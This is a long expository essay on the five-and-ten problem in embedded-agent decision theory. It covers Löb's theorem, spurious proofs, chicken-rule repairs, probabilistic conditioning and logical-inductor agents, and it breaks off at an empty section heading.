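# Is the five-and-ten problem just an artifact of proof-searching agents?

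## How an agent that searches for proofs comes to take the $5

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory about agents that can reason about themselves. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to end up with as much money as possible, so it should take the ten. Yet one can write a program that has complete knowledge of the situation, makes no logical mistake, and takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. The problem took shape between 2010 and 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI. People there have repeatedly objected that the problem exposes a flaw in programs that act on formal proofs and has little bearing on decision-making in general.

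Textbook decision theory avoids the problem because it gives the agent a function from actions to outcomes, and the agent only has to pick the action with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to somebody playing a video game, who sits outside the game and presses buttons. An agent-environment boundary, given in advance, separates the agent's choice from everything else, so one can vary the choice and hold the rest fixed. An embedded agent has no such boundary. It is part of the world it reasons about, and it may be able to deduce its own action like any other fact about that world. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has the source code of both its world and itself, and can reason from both. If it deduces that it will take the $10, it is unclear what "if I took the $5" could mean, since the agent has already concluded that it won't.

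### The logic

In formal logic, the material conditional "if P then Q", written P → Q, is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the conditional is true whatever Q is. For example, "if 3 is even, then 3 is greater than 100" is true, and logicians call it vacuously true because 3 is not even. So for an agent that in fact takes the $5, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" are both true.

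The agent's proof system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA has sentences about what a given program returns and about what PA itself can prove. The notation □P means "PA proves P".

One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every P, since this says only that a provable sentence is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules that out: if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. In symbols,

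□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, supplies an S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, then PA proves "if S is provable, then P". PA also proves that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, and so it proves P. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → □P. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, so it also proves □S, and from these it proves P.

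If P is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "PA is consistent". By Löb's theorem, PA can't prove this unless PA is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant state the problem with a program A for the agent and a program U for its universe. Quining, a standard trick for writing programs that contain a description of their own text, lets each refer to the other. In outline:

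```
A():  look through proofs, up to some limit, for sentences of the form
         (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if any such proof has x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 5, return 5
      if A() = 10, return 10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always returns 5. This is surprising because the five doesn't pay more than the ten, so one would expect the search to find no proof and the agent to fall back on 10.

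Let P be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0". The derivation goes like this:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then reaches a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe program therefore returns 5 as well, and the first half of P is true in the ordinary way.
4. The agent did not return 10. The second half of P has a false "if" part, so it is true too, vacuously.
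5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the text of the two programs, and PA can reproduce them. So PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof in step 7 a spurious proof. It contains no error, but its conclusion is true only because the agent passes up the $10, which the agent does because it found the proof. They use the wider term "spurious counterfactual" for a claim about an action's consequences that an agent accepts only because it doesn't take that action. This term also applies to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

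PA also proves the intended sentence, with x = 5 and y = 10, in a few lines from the text of U. The agent may well find that proof first, but this doesn't change what it does, because the program acts only on proofs with x > y. The two theorems are compatible, and together they imply that the agent does not return 10, which is correct.

In this universe returning 10 pays 10, so the second half of P can hold only if the agent doesn't return 10. P is therefore equivalent to the statement that the agent returns 5. A LessWrong post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, points out that the agent's rule then amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Löb's theorem applies directly to that rule.

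Step 2 needs care because the agent's search has a limit, and PA can prove P without the proof falling within that limit. (Another post, *Issue with the 5-10 problem*, questions whether the agent can prove this step at all.) The argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch (2016) supplies in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. This version measures length in characters, since a three-line proof might have a line too long for any computer to hold. It concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. If PA proves, for every k, that a proof of p(k) within a certain length would make p(k) true, and the length allowed grows fast enough with k, then p(k) holds for every k above some threshold, and PA proves that too. When k is the agent's search limit and p(k) is P, this means that the agent takes the $5 if its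 search limit is above the threshold. An agent whose search is too short to find any proof with x > y falls back on its default and takes the $10.

Critch's example is a pair of identical programs, each of which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. If the limit on their proof searches is large enough, both cooperate. Most people at first expect both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's. According to Critch, all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists who met the question without hints got it wrong at first, Critch included. Expecting A's search to find no proof is the same mistake.

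### Why the mirror argument fails

A reader called Jozdien asked why, if Löb's theorem can establish that the ten is worthless, it can't also establish that the five is. The question was posted under *Decision Theory* (2018), one of a series of posts in which Demski and Garrabrant published an earlier version of their text. Let M be the mirror sentence, "A() = 10 → U() = 10, and A() = 5 → U() = 0". Suppose M is provable. Then surely the agent takes the $10, so "A() = 5" is false and M is true. By Löb's theorem, M would then be provable as well, and the agent would have to return both 5 and 10.

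The trouble is in "surely". A proof of M doesn't make this agent return 10. It returns 10 only if the search ends without a single proof that has x > y. To get from □M to "the agent returns 10", PA would have to establish that no such proof lies within the limit. But an inconsistent PA would prove M and P and everything else, and the agent would return 5. So the mirror argument needs the consistency of PA as a premise, and PA can't provide that. (A search with a limit is finite, so PA could settle what an empty search contains by retracing all of it, but a proof of that kind is longer than the limit and the agent would never get to it.)

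Eigil Rischel at first suspected that the whole construction was inconsistent, but reached this answer in an exchange with a commenter called Gurkenglas in the same thread. On Rischel's account, choosing 5 requires a proof that 5 is optimal, while choosing 10 requires that there be no such proof. The second condition isn't provably easier to meet, though it may seem easier.

Demski replied to Jozdien that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code, and that reversing the code reverses the result. Suppose the agent instead looks for proofs with y > x, returns 10 if it finds one, and otherwise returns 5. The same Löbian reasoning now makes it take the $10. Both programs take whichever action is not the default, regardless of the size of the bills, and in the second program that happens to be the right action.

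Ian Televan objected in the thread that nobody had defined the program to maximise anything, so its taking the $5 was no failure. Demski answered that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent, and that people had once seriously proposed something like it. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013), a short note from a MIRI workshop, also gives a practical reason for an agent to have a default, which is that realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available. An agent that merely wants at least $7 is safe, because it needs a proof only about the action it then takes, and such a proof can't be vacuous. A maximiser also needs a claim about the action it does not take, and that claim can be vacuously true. The same problem can arise without strict maximising, in an agent with a fallback option that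 it abandons only on proof that something else does better. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that the fallback yields 1, take the $5, and thereby make the claim about the fallback vacuously true.

### Valid proofs, and short ones

The first proof-searching agent of this family came from Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it. The program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) collects theorems of the form "the agent returns this, so the world pays that", up to a maximum length, and returns the action with the highest payoff it has found. Benja Fallenstein was the first to warn that spurious proofs could mislead such agents, and others on the forum asked for a worked case. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gave them one. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these programs were attempts to formalise.)

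The agent in that example accepts a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action; if not, it works the problem out for itself. The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A second program supplies the proof by going through all possible proofs until it finds one of the sentence "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5". If that sentence is provable, the second program finds the proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the sentence becomes true. This implication can itself be proved, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10 even though it has verified every line of the proof. The post concludes that valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions, so it isn't enough for a source of mathematical arguments to be reliable.

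Vladimir Nesov argued in the comments that the second program is dangerous because it skips natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one. The agent in *Embedded Agency* has the same bias built into its test for x > y.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their default was a slight cheat, and they go on to a fairer design. This agent looks for any proof about what the two actions pay and takes the better one. The result depends on the order of the search. If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the natural proof is short and only requires reading off the two branches of U. Since the agent will take the $10, "the $10 pays nothing" is false, and a sound proof system won't prove it. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, another LessWrong post from 2012, writes that when a search is long enough to include the natural proofs, they "kill" the spurious ones.

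That protection depends on the agent finding the natural proof in time. To show that the ten pays 10, a proof has to follow the branch of the universe program that runs when the agent returns 10. A spurious proof doesn't need to follow that branch. It works out what happens at 5 and shows that the agent doesn't return 10, which makes any claim about what happens at 10 vacuously true. If the branch for 10 is changed to include a long computation that still ends in a payment of 10, the natural proof grows with the computation, while the spurious proof stays about the same length. The original and modified universes pay the same for the same actions, and PA can prove it, yet an agent that tries short proofs first may take the $10 in the original and the $5 in the modified one. cousin_it adds that if the long branch ended in a payment of 0, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious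 proof.

Demski told Jozdien that this would be an easy mistake to make. People who build theorem provers think of the proofs as a fixed set to search, and don't usually ask whether the search order could affect which theorems are true.

The argument from length shows how the fairer agent could fail, but it isn't a derivation like the one for the first agent. Step 2 no longer follows as written, because the agent might find another proof before it reaches P. In 2012 a commenter, orthonormal, asked whether one could write a universe program that guarantees that an agent searching through proofs in order of length finds a particular spurious proof first. cousin_it didn't know, and found gaps in the constructions that another commenter, gRR, proposed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen later analysed agents that know their own search order. One of Slepnev's remedies was the chicken rule, which instructs the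 agent to take an action at once if it proves that it will not take that action.

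## The objection, and the repairs that keep proof search

People call the five-and-ten problem an artifact of proof search for different reasons. Some blame the particular program. Others doubt that the agent could prove what the argument needs. Still others think formal logic is the wrong tool for asking what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### Is the program just badly written?

In the thread under Demski and Garrabrant's post, Ian Televan complained that nobody had told the program to maximise anything. Televan also listed every pair of payments, x for the $5 and y for the $10, that is consistent with what the program does: (0, 10), (5, 0), (5, 10) and (10, 10). The program looks for x > y, which holds only for (5, 0), so Televan saw nothing odd in its returning 5.

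Demski agreed that the program doesn't compute a maximum incorrectly, since nobody gave it a function to maximise. But its designer wants it to do well with what it has, and it does badly. Demski's case therefore depends on how easily someone could write such a program by accident, and the early proposals on LessWrong suggest this is easy enough.

Televan also described how a person would choose. You imagine taking one option and getting 10, imagine taking the other and getting nothing, and pick the first. If you thought harder, you would notice that you are determined to take the better option, so the second scenario is impossible. Televan said that people are selectively blind to this detail, and Demski accepted that. Rewriting one bad program still leaves the problem Demski then raised, which is how to formalise the right kind of selective blindness so that an agent reliably gets good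 results from it.

### Can the agent know that it will find the proof?

A LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, disputes the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the $5". If the agent acts on the first proof it finds that favours either bill, it can take this step only if it knows that no proof favouring the $10 comes earlier in the search. The obvious guarantee would be a theorem that no provable sentence has a shorter disproof, but PA can't prove that about itself. If the agent instead looks only for a proof of P, the step is valid, but the programmer has hard-coded the result, since such an agent either takes the $5 or runs forever.

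The program in *Embedded Agency* differs from both of these. It stops early only for proofs that favour the $5, so a proof favouring the $10 can't end the search, and its search limit keeps it from running forever. The derivation therefore holds for that program, although the program is certainly biased. The post is right that something is missing for the fairer agent, which takes whichever bill a proof favours.

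*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies an assumption the derivation needs. Two steps in the derivation go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". These steps can't be valid for every agent, because they would then also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself. They are valid if the agent knows enough about its own search order, for example that any proof of A() = 10 → U() = 0 would come before any proof that gives the $10 a different value.

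This objection reduces the number of agents that fail. It also changes the diagnosis, because a particular piece of self-knowledge causes these agents to fail. A commenter under the post claimed more broadly that the problem isn't specific to any formalisation and concerns what an agent could be thinking in the world where it takes the $5. The poster replied that this was a separate argument and didn't support the disputed step, which seems fair.

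### The wrong kind of "if"

The most general objection is to the use of the material conditional. In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a commenter argued that spurious counterfactuals arise only because people have used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" to reuse proof systems. The commenter expected almost any other design to avoid the problem. Someone replied that an agent using probabilities can also get stuck if it is certain that it will take the $5. The commenter conceded that the problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought it was hard only for particular vulnerable systems.

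The diagnosis is correct, since "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" doesn't become true just because I take the $5, but the difficulty is what to use instead. A boundary between the agent and its environment would be enough. Demski told Televan that the problem is already solved for an agent that can form one, because such an agent thinks only about its environment and ignores what it knows of its own source code. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes the standard way of doing this, causal decision theory. The theory represents the agent's action as a single node in a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links between that node and its causes, sets the node to each action in turn, and works out the consequences. For the two bills, this gives values of $5 and $10.

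But someone has to draw the graph, and an accurate description of a real agent would be about transistors, with no node marked "action". It is harder still to say where the agent ends if it runs on several machines. The boundary can also be drawn in the wrong place, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the graph treats the opponent's move as fixed, with probability p of cooperation, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. The other program does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had cooperated.

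A proof-searching agent doesn't need anybody to locate it in the world. If it proves what follows from "A() = a", the proof covers every place where the program A runs, including inside a twin or a predictor, which was the purpose of using a logical "if". Benson-Tilsen points out that in a simple universe, one could get correct answers by asking what any program that returns a given action would receive. Researchers don't do this because they want to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

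*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, another LessWrong post, shows how a fix can bring the boundary back. Its agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate an action, the agent considers a copy of itself that differs only in taking that action immediately at this decision. It then tries to prove which copy does best. There are no spurious proofs, because the copy's action doesn't depend on what anyone proves. A commenter observed that this seems to work by reintroducing a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. In the twin dilemma, somebody would still have to specify whether forcing the agent's move also forces its twin's.

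Demski holds that the aim is to do decision theory without being given a boundary. If one accepts that aim, the fact that agents with a boundary take the $10 does not resolve the five-and-ten problem. One can reject the aim, but the twin dilemma is a reason not to.

### The chicken rule

It is also possible to keep the logical "if" and repair the search. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented a design based on an idea that Slepnev shared with Vladimir Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. With one, an agent can ask whether a sentence has a proof of any length, so its designer doesn't have to pick a search limit. The agent does the following:

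1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a value u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is no such value for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

The first line is the chicken rule, which Nesov had formulated earlier that year as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". People came to call this playing chicken with the universe.

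For the two bills, the chicken rule works if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the text of U alone. Suppose that PA also proves a spurious value, such as A() = 10 → U() = 0. Since U() can't equal both 10 and 0, PA proves A() ≠ 10. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 10, so PA has proved something false, which can't happen if PA is sound. PA therefore proves no spurious value for either bill, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10.

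The agent never plays chicken, because the rule that would make it do so keeps PA from proving which action the agent won't take. This argument assumes that PA is sound, so PA can't reproduce it, and the agent can't use it to predict its own choice.

Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a second box containing $1,000. The universe program calls A twice, once to make the prediction and once to carry out the choice. PA proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box without needing to be told that the predictor is running its code.

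### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen asked what happens without an explicit chicken rule. The agent again has an oracle. For each action a, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order until it finds a u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u, and it stores that u. It then takes the action with the highest stored value, choosing the higher-numbered action if there is a tie.

The stored value is always either the action's true payment or the first payment on its list. If PA proves a false value for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action, because the false value contradicts the true one. PA then proves every value for that action, so the agent stores the first one on the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payments, the first payment on each list, and the tie-break.

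Suppose the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0. The agent stores 5 for the $5. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent stores 0 for the $10 and takes the $5. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The argument holds whatever the second bill is actually worth, even a million dollars.

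If both lists start with 10 instead, the agent correctly stores 10 for the $10. It stores 10 for the $5 only if PA proves that it doesn't take the $5, and in that case, if PA is sound, it takes the $10. If PA doesn't prove this, the agent stores 5 for the $5 and again takes the $10.

A programmer might also start both lists at 0 and count upwards, but the agent's choice then depends on how the actions are numbered. If the $5 has the higher number, it wins any tie at 0, so a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10 would again make the agent take the $5, and such a proof exists by Löb's theorem. If the $10 has the higher number, the agent takes the $10.

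Benson-Tilsen's general result, that "playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win", applies only to proof-searching agents that have a finite number of actions, an oracle, full descriptions of themselves and the universe, and a fixed list of values for each action. The payment must depend only on the action taken, and PA must be able to prove what each action pays. The designer knows the possible actions and payments but not which action pays what. Under these conditions, the only search orders that guarantee the best available payment are those in which every list starts with a value at least as high as any possible payment. This amounts to playing chicken because a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action appear to pay at least as much as any action could. Other search orders can still get the best payment in a particular universe by luck.

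### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein give a simpler program of the same type, with no separate chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and returns the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. Demski calls this approach modal updateless decision theory (MUDT), after the modal logic of provability used to study it.

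With the two bills, the agent starts with the outcome 10. Suppose it tries the $5 first. If PA proved A() = 5 → U() = 10, the agent would return 5 and receive 5, making the sentence false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove the sentence. The agent then moves on to A() = 10 → U() = 10, which PA does prove, and takes the $10.

If the agent tries the $10 first, it finds the natural proof and stops. Tracing the program then gives a PA proof that the agent returns 10, which makes A() = 5 → U() = 10 vacuously provable after all. This does no harm, because the agent has already chosen. The order of outcomes rules out spurious proofs that lead the agent to a worse action. A proof that the $10 pays nothing can't do that here, because 0 is the last outcome on the list and the agent never gets to it.

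Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument that the agent either gets the best outcome or encounters no spurious proofs. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent must then return either that action, which would make PA unsound, or another action that really does lead to the best outcome.

This agent knows its own source code, uses the material conditional and acts only on formal proofs, yet it takes the $10. So the claim that agents go wrong because they act on proofs is too broad. An agent fails this way only if its search can settle on a low value for an action before testing the high ones, and a designer who knows about spurious proofs can prevent this.

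### Complaints about the repair

Benson-Tilsen found the chicken rule unsatisfying. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its source code would keep the rule. Benson-Tilsen also warns that the rule doesn't extend straightforwardly to probabilities.

In the thread under Demski and Garrabrant's post, a commenter called Shmi raised a more basic difficulty with the rule, asking how a program could act contrary to its own algorithm. Nesov answered that it is trivial to write a program that takes a prediction of its own action as input and does something else. If it always does something else, no predictor can give it a correct prediction. The rule can therefore be implemented with a line of ordinary code.

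*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack and describes a way around it. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other. From scans of its brain, one might prove that it will picture only a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose 10, it would picture a 10, which contradicts that proof, so any claim about what the 10 pays would follow from assuming that it chose 10.

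This doesn't work with an oracle. The two facts about picturing together imply that the agent doesn't choose 10, so PA proves that too, and the chicken rule applies. The complaint is stronger against a real theorem prover, which has found only some of the consequences of its axioms at any given time. Garrabrant makes the same point: a prover might never reach "I take 5" on its own, but reach a longer sentence that joins it to "1+1=2" and complete the Löbian argument from there. A systematic search can prevent this by looking for proofs of A() ≠ a up to a higher limit than it uses for payoffs, because A() ≠ a follows from a spurious value and the natural value in a few more lines. A prover that finds theorems in a haphazard order doesn't have this guarantee.

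The repairs also work only when the agent is evaluating its own options. Soares and Fallenstein apply their procedure to a different program, which always returns Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it proves that Med would yield 3. If the procedure tests Med before High, it reports that Med is the best action. The procedure doesn't provide a general account of what would happen if a program did something else, and it gets its own case right because its output depends on the proofs.

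Benja Fallenstein found a case where an agent that searches from the best outcome down still takes the $5. Taking the $5 pays 5. Taking the $10 pays 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. If PA is sound, it never proves this about an action that the agent takes, so an agent that takes the $10 gets 10.

To see why, let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, then PA proves that it doesn't". Suppose PA proves Q. Then PA also proves that taking the $10 pays 0. The agent's search ends at the latest when it tests whether the $5 pays 5, so it takes the $10 only if it has found a proof that the $10 pays 10 or 5. Combined with the proof that the $10 pays 0, this would give a proof that the agent doesn't take it. So Q follows from the assumption that PA proves Q, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Q. If the agent took the $10, PA would have proved something false, so it takes the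 $5.

The chicken rule, whether explicit or built into the search order, keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take the $10. But the only case PA leaves open is one where the agent takes the $10 because PA has proved that it won't, and Fallenstein's universe pays nothing in exactly that case. This universe falls outside Benson-Tilsen's theorem because its payments depend on what PA can prove as well as on the action. Demski recommends searching from the best outcome down as a good tool against spurious proofs, but adds that it fails on a similar problem called Troll Bridge.

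## Probabilistic agents that can predict their own action

Most agents in decision theory and machine learning assign probabilities instead of searching for proofs. They commonly value an action by conditioning on it, which means averaging the payoffs of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the action. If the five-and-ten problem came only from proof search, such an agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent has a problem of its own once it can predict what it will do.

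### Dividing by zero

The probability of an outcome B given an action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, then P(A) is 0. "A and B" can't be more probable than A, so P(A and B) is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The value of taking the $10 is therefore undefined, and the agent can't compare it with the value of taking the $5.

Standard Bayesian theory makes this certainty hard to avoid, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. For an agent that knows its own source code, its action is one of those truths. Real agents can't work out every logical consequence of what they know, but they may still work out their own action.

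Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for the options it is choosing between, so the case where P(A) = 0 would not arise. Alan Hájek has defended such probabilities. Whether a program has them depends partly on its design. An agent that has its own source code and reasons freely about the world may well arrive at a probability for its own action unless something prevents it, so a designer who sides with Spohn and Levi has to build in a restriction.

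### A small chance of doing otherwise

A common suggestion is that no agent can be completely certain of its own action. Even a program that has read all its own code might be running on faulty hardware, so every action has a probability above zero and the agent can divide by it. Demski and Garrabrant answer that the resulting value is defined but not necessarily sensible. In their example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In that case it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to be terrible, and it goes left.

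The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent's circuits fail in one decision out of a million, and each failure makes it grab a bill at random and does $1,000 of damage. Suppose also that the agent takes the $5 whenever its circuits work.

- It takes the $10 only after a failure, so the $10 is worth 10 − 1,000 = −$990.
- It takes the $5 almost always in working order, so the $5 is worth about $4.9995.

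The agent therefore takes the $5, and better hardware doesn't help. Even with one failure in a billion decisions, the $10 is still worth −$990, because the agent calculates that value only from the cases where it takes the $10. Any damage above about $5 makes the $10 worth less than the $5.

Both numbers are accurate forecasts. When this agent takes the $10, it loses $990 on average. But the loss comes from the failure rather than from taking the $10, and conditioning can't distinguish a cause of the loss from something that only accompanies it. An agent could make that distinction by estimating what taking the $10 would cause, but that requires the agent-environment boundary.

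If the agent had started out taking the $10, it would have associated the damage with taking the $5 instead, valued the $5 at 5 − 1,000 = −$995, and kept taking the $10. In the thread under Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, Demski makes a similar point about people. If you know that you will take the $10, you may have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that you would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs do no harm, since you are taking the $10 anyway. But an agent that is taking the $5 can have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10, and these keep it taking the $5.

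Uncertainty about the situation may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously about that case. Suppose it has a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing if this is a five-and-ten problem, and correctly expects $10 otherwise. The agent then values taking the $10 at 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, well below $5.

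### Infinitesimal chances

In the same thread, the commenter Gurkenglas proposed keeping just enough uncertainty to make the division possible. The agent picks a probability p of taking the $10, strictly between 0 and 1, rather than picking a bill. It looks for a proof that its payoff is a particular linear function of p, then chooses the best p for that function. Gurkenglas allows infinitesimal probabilities so that a best p exists. An infinitesimal ε is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

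Suppose the agent found a proof that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0. According to the proof, its expected payoff would be 5(1 − p), where p is its probability of taking the $10. It would therefore choose the smallest allowed value, p = ε, and expect 5 − 5ε. But on average it would actually get 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. The proof's conclusion would be false even though the agent acted on it, so the Löbian argument no longer works.

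Garrabrant replied that this is exploration, since the agent does take the $10 with some small probability, and that mere uncertainty would be worse because nothing would justify it. Gurkenglas answered that events with infinitesimal probability don't actually happen, and that ε is there only to avoid dividing by zero. Garrabrant said the proposal then amounts to giving the agent some private random bits and promising that they change nothing else in the world. Conditioning on a rare pattern in those bits is like intervening to change the agent's action, which is how causal decision theory evaluates actions, so the designer has implicitly supplied the boundary.

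Garrabrant also asked how the agent would know that its payoff is linear in p. The payoff isn't always linear. In matching pennies, the agent wins if its coin shows the same side as its opponent's. Against an opponent who can predict p but not how the coin will land, the agent's chance of winning rises until p reaches 1/2 and then falls. Even with the two bills, an agent that proves that its p is 1/2 and its payoff is 7.5 has found only one point, which isn't enough to determine a line.

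The last example in the exchange has a twin in it. The agent and an exact copy each face the two bills, and a consistency checker gives both of them nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove two things:

- The twins do the same thing, so the payoff is 5 + 5p.
- By Löb's theorem, the twin takes the $5. An agent that took the $10 would then get nothing, so the payoff is 5 − 5p.

Gurkenglas hadn't said what the agent should do with two functions, so Garrabrant assumed that it defaults to taking the $5. Then both twins take the $5, which completes the Löbian argument. The agent ignores proofs about its own action because it always has some chance of acting otherwise, but this proof is about something outside the agent. One could instead have the agent take an action on which the two functions disagree. Garrabrant noted that this is very similar to the chicken rule, and that with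 such a rule the rest of the proposal is hardly needed.

Gurkenglas replied that neither proof works, because each twin independently has an infinitesimal chance ε of switching. The twins match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and the expected payoff is 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which rounds to 10.

The exchange ended there. Gurkenglas's answer does block both proofs, but the calculation assumes that both twins usually take the $10. If both usually take the $5 and switch only with a small probability ε, a twin that switches will almost certainly find the other still taking the $5, and the checker will give them nothing. The expected payoff is then 10ε for taking the $10 and 5 − 5ε for taking the $5, so conditioning gives the twins no reason to change.

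### An agent guided by a betting market

A more detailed example uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including ones it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It runs a market in which traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders who bet well have more money to move later prices.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills. Each day it outputs A, which is 5 or 10, and its payoff is U = A/10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent gets the expected value of U given A = 5 and given A = 10 from the market. It outputs 5 if the first value is higher and 10 otherwise.

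One would hope that the agent settles on 10 as the market learns. Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors it settles on 5. The construction gives a single trader most of the money at the start, and each day then goes as follows:

1. The rich trader spends everything on conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. These bets hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 given A = 5 and at about 0 given A = 10.
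2. The other traders don't have enough money to move either number much.
3. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and returns 5.
4. The payoff is 0.5, as the rich trader's bets on the $5 implied, so the trader loses nothing on them.
5. The bets on the $10 are void, because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing on those either.
6. The rich trader still has its money and does the same thing the next day.

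A trader who knows what the $10 is really worth can bet against the rich one at excellent odds. But those bets are void too, so the better-informed trader never earns the money it would need to correct the price. (The construction assumes that the market learns the day's action and payoff before the next round. If it doesn't, the trick still works on a more widely spaced sequence of days.)

In the comments, William_S asked whether one could add traders with enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum, so that the rich trader would lose its wealth. SamEisenstat answered that the market's expectations make no difference, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes. This is a more precise version of Garrabrant's answer to Gurkenglas that uncertainty won't substitute for exploration.

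A more serious objection to the example came from cousin_it, who pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle can solve the problem by proof, even without an explicit chicken rule, and concluded that the problem lies in the approximation rather than in what is being approximated. SamEisenstat agreed that ideas from provability can handle this instance. The fix would be to make the inductor respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved. Since it is easy to prove that if A = 10 then U = 1, such an inductor has to put all the probability of "A = 10" on cases where U = 1. As long as that probability isn't zero, the expected payoff given A = 10 is then 1, however much money the rich trader has.

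SamEisenstat argued that the example represents problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to, at least with the computing power it has, and must generalise from experience. Most decisions outside logic puzzles are like that. In such problems, no theorem or observation contradicts a rich trader's prediction about an action the agent never takes. This defence seems logically right to me, but the construction relies on an extreme starting point.

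SamEisenstat conceded that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people analyse worst cases instead, such as a hostile trader with most of the money. SamEisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

### Forced and permitted beliefs

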